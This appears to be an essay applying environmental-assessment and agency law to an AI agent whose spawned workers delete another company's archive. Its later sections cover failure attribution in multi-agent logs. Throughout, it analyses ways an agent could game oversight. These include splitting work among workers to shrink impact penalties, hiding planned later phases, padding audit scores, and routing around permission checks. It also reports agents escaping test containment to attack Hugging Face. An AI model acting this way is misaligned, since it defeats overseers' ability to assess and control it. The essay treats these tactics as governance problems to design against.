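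The ruling on the Barents Sea licenses is relevant to when A must make these estimates. A has to assess the workers before launching them, because they start deleting files at once. The small model does no harm to the files while it is being trained, so A could wait until the firm decides whether to switch it on. By then the firm will have paid for the training and may have budgeted for the expected savings, so it may be reluctant to leave the model off.

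## How do assessors keep a project from being split to look small?

A developer can try to avoid a difficult assessment by dividing the project, which lawyers call segmentation. If one long road through a forest would need a full study, the developer can apply to build three short roads and describe each as minor.

Assessors who add up cumulative effects will catch some project splitting. But Local Government Lawyer's *When two become one* points out that adding up the effects of two developments is generally narrower than assessing them as a single project. And if every piece seems too small to need an assessment, there may be no assessor to add up the effects.

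### Why thresholds invite splitting

Governments exempt small projects such as garages and garden walls from environmental assessment because studying every one would take too much work. In the European Union, some kinds of waste plant always need an assessment if they can handle more than 100 tonnes a day, according to the European Commission's *Environmental Impact Assessment of Projects* (2022). A company that wants to handle 180 tonnes a day therefore has a reason to apply for two plants of 90 tonnes each. Smaller projects may still need an assessment, because national governments decide which ones do, either case by case or by setting their own thresholds.

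Ireland set size thresholds below which projects needed no assessment: 50 hectares for peat extraction, 70 for new forestry and 100 for land reclamation. *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999), a European Court of Justice judgment, sets out the Commission's complaints about the results. In the Burren, a limestone landscape with unusual plants and ancient remains, a survey had found 59 newly cleared sites that averaged only 4.3 hectares each but covered 256 hectares in total. At Clonfinane Bog, peat extraction began in 1994 without an assessment because the site was below the threshold. When someone first asked in 1996 whether it needed one, the site had already grown past 50 hectares.

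Ireland's forestry rule guarded against splitting by counting any adjacent land that the same applicant had planted in the previous three years. The Commission objected that several developers could still cover a whole conservation area with trees if each stayed below 70 hectares. Ireland replied that the Commission had not proved that anyone had abused the thresholds in this way. The Court sided with the Commission. According to the environmental news site edie, it accepted that the thresholds ignored cumulative effects and would let developers avoid assessment by splitting their projects.

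A small project can also do great harm in the wrong place. Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice rules on criteria that determine requirement to assess* describes a plan for a hotel and ice rink on 1.55 hectares in the historic center of Vienna. Austrian law required an assessment only for projects above 15 hectares and 150,000 square meters of floor space, and the Court found these thresholds incompatible with EU law.

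In other cases the courts have looked at how the pieces fit together. Estates Gazette's *Environmental impact assessment and artificial project splitting* describes a 2013 English case in which a developer had separate permissions for a plant to make fuel and a power plant about a kilometer away to burn it. An underground pipe would connect them. The Court of Appeal held that the council should have treated the two plants as one project.

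Nobody knows how many projects escape assessment by being split, since a successful split leaves no assessment to study. Enríquez de Salamanca (2016), in *Project splitting in environmental impact assessment*, looked mainly at Spain and concluded that splitting is much more common than people generally accept. The paper's suggested remedies include examining projects case by case instead of relying on thresholds.

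### A road and the timber it served

NEPA's threshold is less exact because it depends on whether the effects would be significant. An agency can write a shorter assessment first and stop there if it finds no significant impact, so dividing a project can still help avoid a fuller review.

In *Thomas v. Peterson* (Ninth Circuit, 1985), the US Forest Service wanted to build a gravel road into a roadless part of a national forest in Idaho so that it could sell the timber there. It assessed the road without the timber sales, then each sale without the road or the other sales. Every assessment found no significant impact. Ranchers, hunters, conservationists and others sued.

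The lower court thought that studying the road and the sales together would require "needless speculation". That is hard to believe, because the Forest Service approved two of the sales within 17 months of approving the road. The Ninth Circuit reversed the decision and required one impact statement covering the road and the sales. AASHTO's case summary, *Thomas v. Peterson*, quotes the court's main reason, which was that the sales could not go ahead without the road and nobody would have built the road without the sales.

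The court relied on the Council on Environmental Quality's 1978 regulations, which required agencies to assess "connected actions" together. Actions were connected if any of these was true:

- One action automatically triggered another.
- One could not go ahead unless the other happened first or at the same time.
- Both were interdependent parts of a larger action and depended on it for their justification.

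The IFC test for a mine and its railway is stricter than the second item on this list, because it requires each to depend on the other, while the second item requires only that one depend on the other.

### Four projects on one pipeline

Pipelines are harder to judge than the logging road, because a short stretch of new pipe can be useful by itself. In the D.C. Circuit's *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2014), the company Tennessee Gas was adding wider pipe alongside an old line that carried gas from Pennsylvania to New Jersey. It applied for four projects of about 130, 7, 40 and 8 miles. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) assessed the 40-mile project without the others and found no significant impact. During that review, the 130-mile project was under construction and FERC was considering applications for the other two. According to the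 environmental groups that sued, the 40-mile project cleared 265 acres of forest and the four together permanently cleared 628.

The court asked whether each project had "logical termini", meaning sensible end points, and "substantial independent utility", meaning it would be worth having without the rest. FERC argued that no end point on the line was more logical than another. The court replied that, by that reasoning, FERC could have approved the pipeline in one-foot sections.

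FERC's better argument was that each project had its own customers under contract for the extra gas. But FERC's own policy required the company to find customers before any expansion, so the contracts did not show that the projects were independent. All the gas passed through all four sections on its way to New Jersey. The earlier work also made the later work more productive. The 130-mile project added 350,000 units of gas a day, and the 40-mile project added 636,000, almost six times as much per mile. The court ruled that FERC had unlawfully segmented its review.

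Tennessee Gas said it did not know at the start that it would end up upgrading the whole line. The court accepted that this might be true, but held that FERC still had to look at the whole line once the connections became clear. A project can therefore be segmented without any plan to deceive. The court also said that if ten years had separated the projects, they might well have counted as independent.

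Judge Brown, of the D.C. Circuit, agreed that FERC had neglected the cumulative effects but would not have ruled on segmentation. Several of the projects were finished by then, so the most FERC could do was study the cumulative effects more thoroughly.

### Phases that come later

A developer can also split a project over time, keeping the second phase out of the assessment by proposing only the first. This is hard to prevent under federal law because NEPA applies to actual proposals.

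California's rule is stricter. In *Laurel Heights* (1988), the state's Supreme Court considered a university's plan to move pharmacy researchers into a building in San Francisco. At first they would use about 100,000 square feet, because the state transport department was leasing space there. Once the rest became available, the university would use all 354,000 square feet, and occupants would increase from about 460 to 860. The environmental report did not discuss the effects of this expansion. The university argued that it had not formally decided how to use the extra space.

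The court held that a report has to cover a future phase if both of these are true:

- The phase is a reasonably foreseeable consequence of the initial project.
- It will probably change the scope or nature of the initial project, or its environmental effects.

The expansion met both conditions. The decision wasn't formal, but that made no difference because the university's chancellor had already announced in a newsletter that the whole building would become a biomedical research center. The university had to discuss the expansion's effects in general terms, though it did not have to predict them exactly. It could leave out ideas that were only "a gleam in a planner's eye".

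The test depends on evidence of what the developer really intends. That evidence may be easier to find for an AI agent than for a university, since A's plans may appear in its written reasoning or task messages. But if a designer penalized A for the later phases it wrote down, A would have a reason to stop writing them down.

### How these claims fare now

US courts have recently been unreceptive to claims of segmentation. Danko, Hernandez and Wagner's *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)* counts 32 federal appeals court decisions on NEPA that year. Four involved segmentation, and the agencies won all four.

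In two of the cases, FERC had no authority over the other half of the supposed project, which was a facility that a state had to approve in one case and a power company's gas turbine in the other. In a third, the court said the Army Corps of Engineers did not have to study effects that depended on other people's independent decisions. In the remaining case, the closest to *Delaware Riverkeeper*, a pipeline company was replacing some compressors and also expanding its capacity, and the court accepted FERC's view that these were separate projects.

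We can't learn much from four cases about how strong such claims are. But courts have generally become more deferential to agencies since *Seven County*, even though that ruling left room for treating closely related projects as one. Danko, Smith and colleagues report in *2025 NEPA Case Law Update* that agencies won 56% of the year's cases before the decision and 92% after it. The Council has also repealed the 1978 definition of connected actions.

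Challengers sometimes do better by arguing about cumulative effects. In a case from before *Seven County*, which Danko and colleagues list under cumulative effects, the Forest Service had split a second forest project off from an earlier one after a fire. The court agreed that the agency should have discussed the two projects' combined effects.

The rulings about authority suggest that a plan could also be split between approvers. If one manager at the firm approves A's workers and another approves new models, each could decline to consider the other half because it is someone else's decision. The firm would need someone with authority over the whole plan.

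### Splitting an AI's score

An AI that can launch workers can split a job far more easily than a company can split a pipeline. The figures below are only illustrative.

Suppose the firm requires a report on any agent that causes more than 10 units of harm. If A launches thirty workers and each causes 9 units, nobody has to report any of the 270 units. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's bands have a similar weakness when an assessor rates agents one at a time, because a parent could use many agents that each fall in the "limited impact" band.

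Removing the threshold doesn't necessarily help. A designer might make the penalty the square of an agent's impact, so that one drastic act costs more than several mild ones. An agent with an impact of 10 would then incur a penalty of 100. If ten agents share the work and each has an impact of 1, the penalties add up to only 10. In general, if n agents share a total impact X equally, the penalty is:

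n × (X / n)² = X² / n

With 100 agents, the total penalty falls to 1. A parent could make it as small as it liked by launching enough workers.

A penalty that rises more slowly than impact encourages the parent to give the whole job to a single powerful agent instead of splitting it. If the penalty is the square root of each agent's impact, ten agents that each have an impact of 1 incur a total penalty of 10, while one agent with an impact of 10 incurs about 3.2.

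| Penalty | One agent, impact 10 | Ten agents, impact 1 each |
|---|---|---|
| Square of each agent's impact | 100 | 10 |
| Square root of each agent's impact | 3.2 | 10 |
| Proportional to the sum over all agents | 10 | 10 |
| Square of the sum over all agents | 100 | 100 |

A penalty proportional to the summed impact of A and all its descendants doesn't change when A divides the work. The sum has to include every generation. In the earlier example, A instructs three workers directly and has 39 descendants in total. If each descendant has an impact of 1 and the formula counts only the three workers A instructed, it penalizes A for 3 of the 39 units.

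Adding up separate scores also fails when the effects interact. If ten agents each delete one of the ten copies of a public record, each deletion scores close to zero and so does the sum, even though the record is lost. The designer would have to measure the combined effect of all ten deletions, which is one reason to score a parent and its creations jointly.

### Which of A's creations belong together?

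Independent utility is harder to judge in A's case than in the pipeline's, because a clean-up is easy to divide. Gas has to pass through every section of the pipe, but each of A's three workers saves the firm money even if the other two never start. A could therefore claim that each worker is a separate project. By the same reasoning, A could launch one worker per file and call each one a separate project, much like FERC's one-foot sections.

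Timing and end points are better guides here. A launches the three workers together, with the same instruction, to do one job. If it divides the files among them alphabetically, there is no sensible boundary between one worker's project and the next, so an assessor should assess all three together.

The nightly script would be useful without the workers, so an assessor could reasonably study it separately. That would change if the workers only labeled files as unneeded and the script deleted every file with that label. An assessor who looked only at a worker would conclude that it adds harmless labels, and one who looked only at the script would conclude that it deletes files someone has already checked. Like the road and the timber sales, the workers and the script would be useless without each other, and an assessor would have to study them together to see the danger to the archive.

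The small model has some utility of its own, because next month's clean-up is worth doing whatever happens this month. But if A trains the model on a record of the workers' decisions, the workers make it easier to build, much as the first pipeline project helped the third. The model may also learn the workers' mistakes.

The answer is clearer under the *Laurel Heights* test. A plans the model from the start, and the model turns a single clean-up into a monthly one, so an assessment that A writes before launching the workers should discuss the model, at least in general terms. If the firm first thought of a model a year later, a separate assessment would be enough.

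### Assessing too much at once

Assessors can also make the opposite mistake of lumping unrelated work together. In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), environmental groups wanted the federal government to write one impact statement covering every coal project in the Northern Great Plains. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed with part of their argument, that if an agency is considering several proposals at the same time and they would have cumulative effects on a region, it must consider those effects together.

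But the Court did not require one statement for the whole region. The government had no plan for developing the region as a unit. By the government's count, the region had only 30 active or proposed mines in 90,000 square miles, few of them within 50 miles of another. The groups argued that the mines would compete for water, and the government replied that the region had many separate water basins. The Court let the agencies decide how much area each statement should cover. They had already written a joint statement for several projects in one coal basin.

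The dispute over water suggests grouping AI agents by what they can affect. Two mines that draw on the same basin belong in the same study, and so do two workers that can delete the same files or different copies of the same record. A worker that translates a contract on the same day can be assessed separately, even if A launched it too.

A shared system alone isn't enough reason to group agents together. In an earlier case about widening a highway near Washington, the D.C. Circuit noted that every road in a network helps traffic on the others. If that made them all one project, nobody could assess a road separately. Almost every agent in the firm uses the storage system, so grouping them on that basis would create the same problem.

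Joint assessments also take more time and work. An assessor who checks every pair of agents for interference has 3 pairs to check among three workers, but 780 among A and its 39 descendants. The law firm Hunton's *DC Circuit Invalidates FERC Approval of Natural Gas Pipeline* predicted that *Delaware Riverkeeper* would widen the reviews of pipeline projects and delay their approval. FERC did not always agree to wider reviews. JD Supra's *Timing is almost everything* describes its refusal to assess another company's 30-mile expansion together with three of that company's other projects.

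Lumping jobs together can also distort an AI's choices. Suppose A does two unrelated jobs, each with an impact of 10, under a penalty equal to the square of the total impact. The penalty is 10² + 10² = 200 if the jobs are assessed separately but 20² = 400 if they are assessed together, so A might refuse a useful second job only because it had already done the first. A proportional penalty avoids this because it is the same either way, but it lacks the extra deterrent that squaring provides against a single drastic act.

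For a long series of small launches, keeping a running total takes less work than doing a new joint study each time. A could count what its descendants have deleted and stop for a full assessment whenever the total passed a limit. Ireland's forestry rule used a running total like this, counted over three years. A time window like that would suit people better than an AI successor, which could wait for old deletions to drop out of the count and then start again.

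## Who answers in law for an agent appointed by an agent?

If a worker deletes the archive and the company that owned it seeks $1 million, a court may have to decide who owes the money. Judges have dealt with a similar problem for centuries, because human agents often pass work to someone the client has never met.

### When a human agent appoints another

In American common law, an agent is someone who agrees to act on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The standard summary of the rules is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), which judges often follow but don't have to. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, examines which of its rules would suit AI.

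Suppose a homeowner asks a real estate agent to sell her house. She chose that agent, so normally the agent can't hand the job to someone else. Kolt describes two exceptions. The agent can appoint a subagent if something the owner said or did gives the agent good reason to believe she consents. The agent can also appoint one in an emergency, to protect her interests when she can't be reached. For example, if a storm tears off the roof while she is on a long flight, the agent can send someone to cover the hole.

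If the subagent signs a contract that the agent had authority to sign, the contract binds the owner as if the agent had signed it. If the subagent leaves a tap running and floods the house, the agent is liable to the owner for the damage, even if the agent chose the subagent carefully. If the owner didn't validly consent to the subagent's appointment, the subagent's contracts generally don't bind her unless she led outsiders to believe that the subagent could act for her.

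Some people an agent recruits are what lawyers call coagents, rather than subagents. For example, when a manager hires a clerk for a company, the clerk becomes another agent of the company. The manager is responsible for his or her own mistakes, such as ignoring a bad reference, but not for the clerk's.

A resembles the manager more than the real estate agent, since its workers use the firm's account and handle the firm's files. The firm probably consented to the workers when it chose a product that routinely launches them. If someone at the firm had told A to do the job alone, launching workers would have exceeded A's authority. The emergency exception would seldom apply, because A can message the firm in a second and dealing with storage costs can wait until morning.

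### Employees, contractors and duties that stay put

An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If a courier on a delivery round knocks down a cyclist, the courier company has to pay. If the courier had instead taken the van to the beach for the day, the company normally wouldn't have to pay, because the trip had nothing to do with its business. The worker deleted the archive while doing the job A gave it, so a human employee who did the same would have been acting in the course of work.

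A company that hires an independent contractor, such as a roofer who decides how to do the work, generally isn't liable for the contractor's carelessness, but it is still liable for its own. Under the Restatement, as Kolt reports, a principal is liable for harm caused by its negligence in "selecting, training, retaining, supervising, or otherwise controlling" an agent. The person harmed has to show what the principal did wrong and that the harm was foreseeable.

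A company keeps some legal duties even when it hires someone else to do the work. In many US states, a shop has to keep its floor reasonably safe for customers. If a contractor mends the floor badly and a customer falls through it, the customer can claim damages from the shop.

If the firm had promised the other company that it would preserve the archive, it would have broken that promise whether a worker, the nightly script or an employee deleted it, so a court wouldn't need to decide whether the worker was an agent or a tool. But the rule helps only people the firm already owed such a duty. If the archive had belonged to the firm, and the other company had merely read it regularly, that company might have no claim against anyone.

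If A and the worker were people, the answers would depend on their relationship:

| The worker is | Does A owe the firm for the worker's mistake? | Does the firm owe the archive's owner? |
|---|---|---|
| A's subagent | yes | yes, if the deletion was within the worker's authority or the firm approved it afterwards |
| an employee A hired for the firm | only if A was careless | yes, if the worker was doing its job |
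| a contractor A hired for the firm | only if A was careless | usually only if the firm was careless or had a duty it couldn't delegate |

The last column assumes that the deletion was a legal wrong, such as carelessly destroying someone else's property.

### What carries over to AI

Under the Restatement, only people and bodies that can hold rights and owe obligations, such as companies, can be agents. A and its workers therefore aren't agents in law. The owner of the flooded house could claim from the real estate agent, who probably has insurance. But nobody can sue A, and it has no money, so the loss in the firm's case has to fall on the firm, the company that supplied A, the company that trained its model, or the archive's owner.

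Kolt looks to agency law for rules worth copying, but doesn't argue that courts should apply it to AI directly. One rule is that an agent must read instructions reasonably and sometimes ask what they mean. A sensible clerk whose boss said "delete what we no longer need" would assume the boss didn't mean other people's property, and would ask if in doubt.

An agent must also tell the principal about any facts that matter to the job. This duty is harder to apply, since researchers can't reliably establish what an AI "knows". Kolt also asks whether an AI subagent should report only to the agent that appointed it or to the human principal as well. If a worker noticed another company's name on the archive and reported it only to A, A could leave it out of its summary for the firm.

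The law's usual ways of controlling agents work poorly on AI agents. A human agent may work harder for a commission and behave better for fear of a fine, prison or a ruined reputation. A cares about none of these unless its designer makes it care. Kolt warns that making it care could backfire, because an AI that valued its own money would have a conflict of interest with its user, and one that valued its freedom might resist being switched off. Punishment also targets bad motives, while AI agents often fail for lack of competence, as with the worker that deleted the archive and gained nothing by it.

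Supervision is difficult too, because agents can act faster than people can check them. Other AI systems could check them instead, but Kolt notes that these systems have the same weaknesses as the agents they watch.

Copying the rules on control could even do harm. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who points out that the more independent an agent is, the less likely its principal is to be liable for it. A company could then reduce its liability by not controlling its AI. Armstrong's parent robot similarly lowers its penalty by building a second robot that it can't call back.

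Kolt suggests asking instead who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. The firm could have told A which files other companies used. A's supplier could have made every worker check for outside users before deleting anything. Both can probably pay. Giving up control would not help either of them, because they could have prevented the harm by keeping control.

The standard of care poses a similar problem. The law expects more care from an agent with special skills. If courts applied this rule to AI, A's small model, which only does clean-ups, would have to meet a higher standard than a general assistant doing the same job. Kolt fears that the richest developers would then avoid building specialized agents and leave them to companies that would build them less safely.

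### Firebreaks need money behind them

Tomašev and colleagues propose a liability firebreak, which would make someone liable in the gap between the firm and the worker. An agent that continued past the firebreak without asking for new authority would in effect insure the user against whatever happened further down the chain.

A can't insure anybody, so its acceptance of liability is worth only what someone else has put up to back it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents put up a deposit before starting a task. A deposit equal to the three workers' expected loss of $30,000 would cover 3% of a $1 million archive. A $1 million deposit would cover the whole archive but tie up far more money than most clean-ups could save.

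Insurance suits a rare, large loss better. An insurer that covered many launches like A's could charge a little over $30,000 for each and pay for a lost archive in full. Before launching the workers, A could also compare the premium with what the clean-up would save the firm, and should leave the files alone if the saving is smaller. A firebreak alone doesn't provide a figure for that comparison. The insurer would still have to estimate the risk, and could easily get it wrong for a new kind of agent.

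If nobody backs A, it has to stop and ask. An employee might then receive a list of 40,000 files with a button marked "approve". Tomašev and colleagues recognize that people who get too many requests start approving them without thinking. They also warn against creating a "moral crumple zone", a term from earlier work for a person who has no real control over the outcome and is there to absorb the blame. The employee would be in that position if A's request didn't mention that another company used some of the files. A firebreak works only if A gives the employee enough information to refuse.

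### Limits on what an agent can pass on

A real estate agent who can accept only offers above $400,000 can't authorize a subagent to accept less. The same limit for AI would stop A from giving administrator rights to a worker if A lacks them. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Dias Ferreira, 2026) includes "authority containment" in a framework for AI assistants that act under a lasting mandate from a person or organization.

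This limit would not have saved the archive if A had permission to delete it. Tomašev and colleagues favour the stricter principle of least privilege, under which a delegate gets only the permissions it needs. If A had given the worker access only to folders that nobody outside the firm used, the worker could not have touched the archive, but someone would have had to know which folders those were.

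Neither rule limits the total. As with inherited impact penalties, the workers would also have to share one allowance.

Dias Ferreira also distinguishes an agent's principal, who authorizes what it does, from its owner, who keeps it running and can shut it down. The principal answers for the agent's behavior while the principal's mandate is in force, and the owner answers for it if nobody holds a mandate.

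That helps with the small model, which may still be deleting files when A no longer exists. Suppose a hosting company owns and runs the model for the firm. As long as the firm wants the monthly clean-ups, the firm answers for them. If the firm cancels them and the model carries on, the hosting company becomes responsible, which gives it a good reason to switch the model off. The rule doesn't depend on A, or on how many agents came between the firm and the model. It is less clear what should happen if the firm forgets about the model and never cancels the clean-ups.

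### Grading agents on their delegates

Human agents build reputations partly through the people they hire. *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) proposes a system that could build similar reputations for AI agents that work for pay. Before a job, the parties sign a statement of what the agent must and must not do. Afterwards, a panel of software checkers and, where needed, human arbiters decides whether the agent did it, who was at fault and how much was lost. The result goes into a reliability record, which affects how closely checkers examine the agent's later jobs.

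The evidence can include a log of which agent passed work to which, so a client could use such a system to grade A on the delegates it picks, much as courts hold principals liable for careless selection. But A's three workers are copies of the same model, so A hardly selected them. A useful grade would have to cover the instructions and permissions A chose for them.

Grades are also slow to reveal rare harms. If each launch has a 1% chance of destroying something valuable, an agent will complete 100 launches without a loss about 37% of the time, and an agent with twice that risk will do so about 13% of the time. A clean record over 100 launches is only modest evidence that an agent is the safer one.

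An agent with a bad record might also start again under a new name, or hand its work to a successor with no record. To prevent this, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving every agent in a market a permanent identity tied to a verified human or corporate owner. This would include agents that other agents help to create, so people could at least trace the small model's record back to the firm.

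### Treating a group of agents as one company

The same paper takes company law as a model for handling harm that no single agent fully caused. When a company's staff do damage together, the victim can sue the company without working out which employee was most at fault. Tomašev and colleagues think lawmakers and engineers could create something similar for groups of agents.

If A, its workers and the small model formed one body, the archive's owner would not have to prove which worker sent the command, or whether the fault lay in A's instruction or the worker's choice. Splitting the job among more workers would not change who had to pay.

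A company makes a good defendant because it has a registered name, its own money, and directors who can speak for it in court. A group of agents would have to get all of these from its owner. If the owner's liability were limited to the money the group held, as a shareholder's is usually limited to the price of the shares, the owner would have a reason to keep little money in the group. Requiring minimum capital or insurance could reduce that problem.

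Someone also has to decide which agents belong to the group. This is fairly easy for A's workers, which have one parent and one principal. It is much harder when ten firms' agents each delete one copy of the same public record, because those agents have no common owner and may have no information about each other.

### What the law provides now

As of December 2026, none of these proposals is law, and someone with a claim usually has to look beyond the agents for a person or company to sue.

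California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, makes this a little easier. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI can't escape a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This prevents the defendant from applying to an AI the view, held by some philosophers, that a later agent's free choice relieves the earlier one of responsibility. But the statute creates no new right to compensation. The archive's owner would still have to prove negligence or some other wrong, and the firm could still argue that it could not have foreseen the loss or that someone else was partly to blame.

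The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive goes further for consumers. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market or enter service after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer must pay for harm from a defective product even if it took every care, and a court can presume a defect when the technology is too complex for the victim to prove one. A company that substantially modifies a product can become its manufacturer, so the firm might count as the maker of the small model that A trained.

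However, only individuals can claim under the directive, and it doesn't cover data that people use for professional purposes. A family might have a claim if a worker deleted their photographs, but the company that lost its archive would not.

In the US Congress, the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That seems to cover the loss of the archive, since nobody meant a worker to delete it. The archive's owner could bring a claim directly against the developer, however many agents lay between them. It is harder to say who developed the small model, because a company trained the base model and A did the rest on the firm's behalf. The act was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, the newsletter Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 4, 2026). In October, Representative Lori Trahan proposed a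 separate CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026 over an attack in July in which hundreds of the company's experimental agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The case may show how far existing law can reach. The state is suing over what OpenAI itself did and failed to do, so the court doesn't have to decide whether the AI agents were agents in the legal sense, or which of them led the others.

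The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them without the safeguards it puts on public versions, in an environment they could escape. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already got out. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

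The state also says that the models "do not behave predictably". Such unpredictability is why Kolt doubts that a foreseeability requirement suits AI agents. But it doesn't necessarily excuse OpenAI, because a company can foresee a kind of harm without being able to predict the victim or the method. If OpenAI knew that its models could attack computer networks and might do so without instructions, their unpredictability was a reason for stronger containment. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame similarly depends on how we describe the harm.

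Whether the attack was foreseeable depends on what OpenAI knew beforehand. The state says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the allegation that it had made only 27 of these incidents public. Incidents that OpenAI knew about before July would strengthen the case for foreseeability, while later ones would only show that the danger continued. OpenAI holds most of the evidence, and *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's complaint that the company answered its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted documents.

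OpenAI has acknowledged that its models bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet. According to Xinhua, the company says it is building more isolated test environments, tightening internet access and adding monitoring, and that the incident did not affect customer data. Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. The state still has to prove its allegations.

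Even if the state wins, victims may receive little of the money. The state relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which concerns rights that a community shares. It asks the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, give up any profits from them and return any money it obtained improperly. It also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted 80 violations by each, the penalties would come to $400,000, but a different way of counting could produce a much larger sum. A company that had lost an archive would probably need to bring its own claim for the $1 million.

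The archive's owner could use the state's reasoning in that claim. The firm could argue that any one launch was unlikely to cause a loss, but after hundreds of launches it could hardly say it had no reason to expect a loss.

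## Can harm done by many agents be traced to the one that began it?

To win a claim over the archive, its owner has to show who deleted it and on whose instructions. A designer needs the same facts to check A's forecasts against what its workers did. Both depend on records kept at the time.

### What the records must contain

Suppose the storage system's log has one line about the archive's deletion, with a worker's account name, the file name and the time. The owner could show that this worker deleted the archive, but not that A launched the worker or what A told it.

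In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) list what an investigator would need on record for each action that matters: the kind of action, its inputs and outputs, the time, and the context, such as who called the agent and whether anyone gave approval. Handing work to another agent is an action that matters, so the record should have an entry for every launch, with the task message A wrote. An investigator could then see whether A had left the other firm out of the message.

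Failed attempts also matter, because deleting the archive by another route after a permission check blocked the worker's first attempt looks much worse than running one routine command. Nian and colleagues found that current tools rarely track retries, approvals and handovers.

A detailed log can still lack the one fact needed to answer a question. Suppose the firm forbids its agents to delete any file that an outsider has opened in the past 90 days. If the log doesn't show who opened each file, nobody can tell from it whether the worker broke the rule.

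Records also have to be hard to alter. In a well-protected log, each entry is linked mathematically to the one before, so changing an old entry breaks the links after it. A digital signature lets outsiders check the log without trusting the firm. But a signature added after the harm proves only that nobody has changed the log since it was signed.

The nightly script needs much less of this, because an investigator who has its rules and the list of files it processed can run it again and get the same deletions. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) compares systems on six kinds of evidence about a decision. Systems with fixed rules fully supply five of the six, and systems of several agents fully supply none. The comparison is based on analysis of typical designs, not tests of working systems.

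### Two measures of a delegation chain

Nian and colleagues write the chain of responsibility backwards, from the agent that acted to the original principal. For the archive, it runs from the worker to A to the firm. An investigator starts with the worker and works back until the records run out. Two measures show how far investigators can get on average:

attribution completeness = actions whose whole chain the records show / all relevant actions

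attribution chain depth = total number of parties recovered / all relevant actions

Suppose A's workers, and some helpers that the workers launched, made 100 deletions:

| Deletions | True chain | What the records show | Parties recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | worker, A, firm | worker, A, firm | 3 |
| 30 | worker, A, firm | worker | 1 |
| 10 | helper, worker, A, firm | helper, worker | 2 |

Attribution completeness is 60/100, or 0.6. Attribution chain depth is (60 × 3 + 30 × 1 + 10 × 2)/100, or 2.3, compared with 3.1 if the records were perfect.

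The count stops at the first gap, so if a record named the worker and the firm but not A, the depth for that deletion would be 1. This rule is strict but sensible, because without A's name an investigator couldn't find out who wrote the worker's instructions.

Both measures give every deletion the same weight. Completeness could be 0.99 even if the one deletion with a broken chain was that of the archive. If a designer rewarded A for high completeness, A could also raise its score by making many harmless deletions with unbroken chains. Weighting each deletion by the value of the file would help with both problems, but only if those values were known.

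Nian and colleagues also describe their own tool, which checks and records each tool call before it runs. It records which agent made the call but not the full chain of agents above it, so for the archive it would probably give a depth of 1. OpenAI's naming scheme, with names like "/root/reviewer/tester", would show the other agents in the chain, but not what each one told the next.

### Finding the step that went wrong

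Even with a complete log, someone has to find the mistake in it, and a log can run to thousands of steps. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models could do this. They collected failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems and labeled each failure with the agent and step responsible. The best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2%.

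Later methods do much better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first has a model map which steps used information from earlier ones, then traces where each suspicious step got its information and what happened to its output. In one failed task, agents had to count the films that appeared on two lists. One agent fetched the right table at step 12, another overlooked a film in it at step 16, and the wrong count appeared at step 19. The method correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error.

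On the 2025 failures, it found the right agent 72.3% of the time and the right step 52.7%. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports almost the same figures, 72.3% and 50.0%. *ASCon* (2026) reaches 81.6% and 63.9% on other tests. In all these results, the step is harder to find than the agent.

The highest scores come from a newer benchmark, which has 12,000 failed runs according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026). Deng and colleagues' method found the right step in 80.3% of 300 text runs from this benchmark, and the right agent in 85.4% of the 89 of those runs used to test for it. But this benchmark seems to be easier than the older one. With the same language model, a simple method that reads the whole log at once found the right step in 69.7% of the new runs and only 17.9% of the old ones. Researchers planted the errors in the new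 runs, and planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

These scores also depend on what counts as the step at fault. Deng and colleagues use the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed. Suppose A left the other firm out of the task message, and the worker then skipped a check that would have revealed it. Correcting either mistake would have saved the archive, so the rule picks A's, the earlier one. Since a parent instructs its workers before they act, this rule will tend to blame the parent whenever its instructions were faulty. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds principles for separating the step that introduced an error from later steps that only passed it on.

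Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, object that such labels are open to dispute. They cite a finding that on older benchmarks, someone who always named the last step would be right 67% to 96% of the time. Their test uses no labels. A model reads a failed run and proposes a replacement for one action. They restore the simulated world to the moment before that action, substitute the replacement, and let the original agent continue from there five times. They then do the same with the agent's original action, in case it would have succeeded on a second try. If the archive survived four runs in five with the replacement and one in five without it, the diagnosis would score 60 percentage points.

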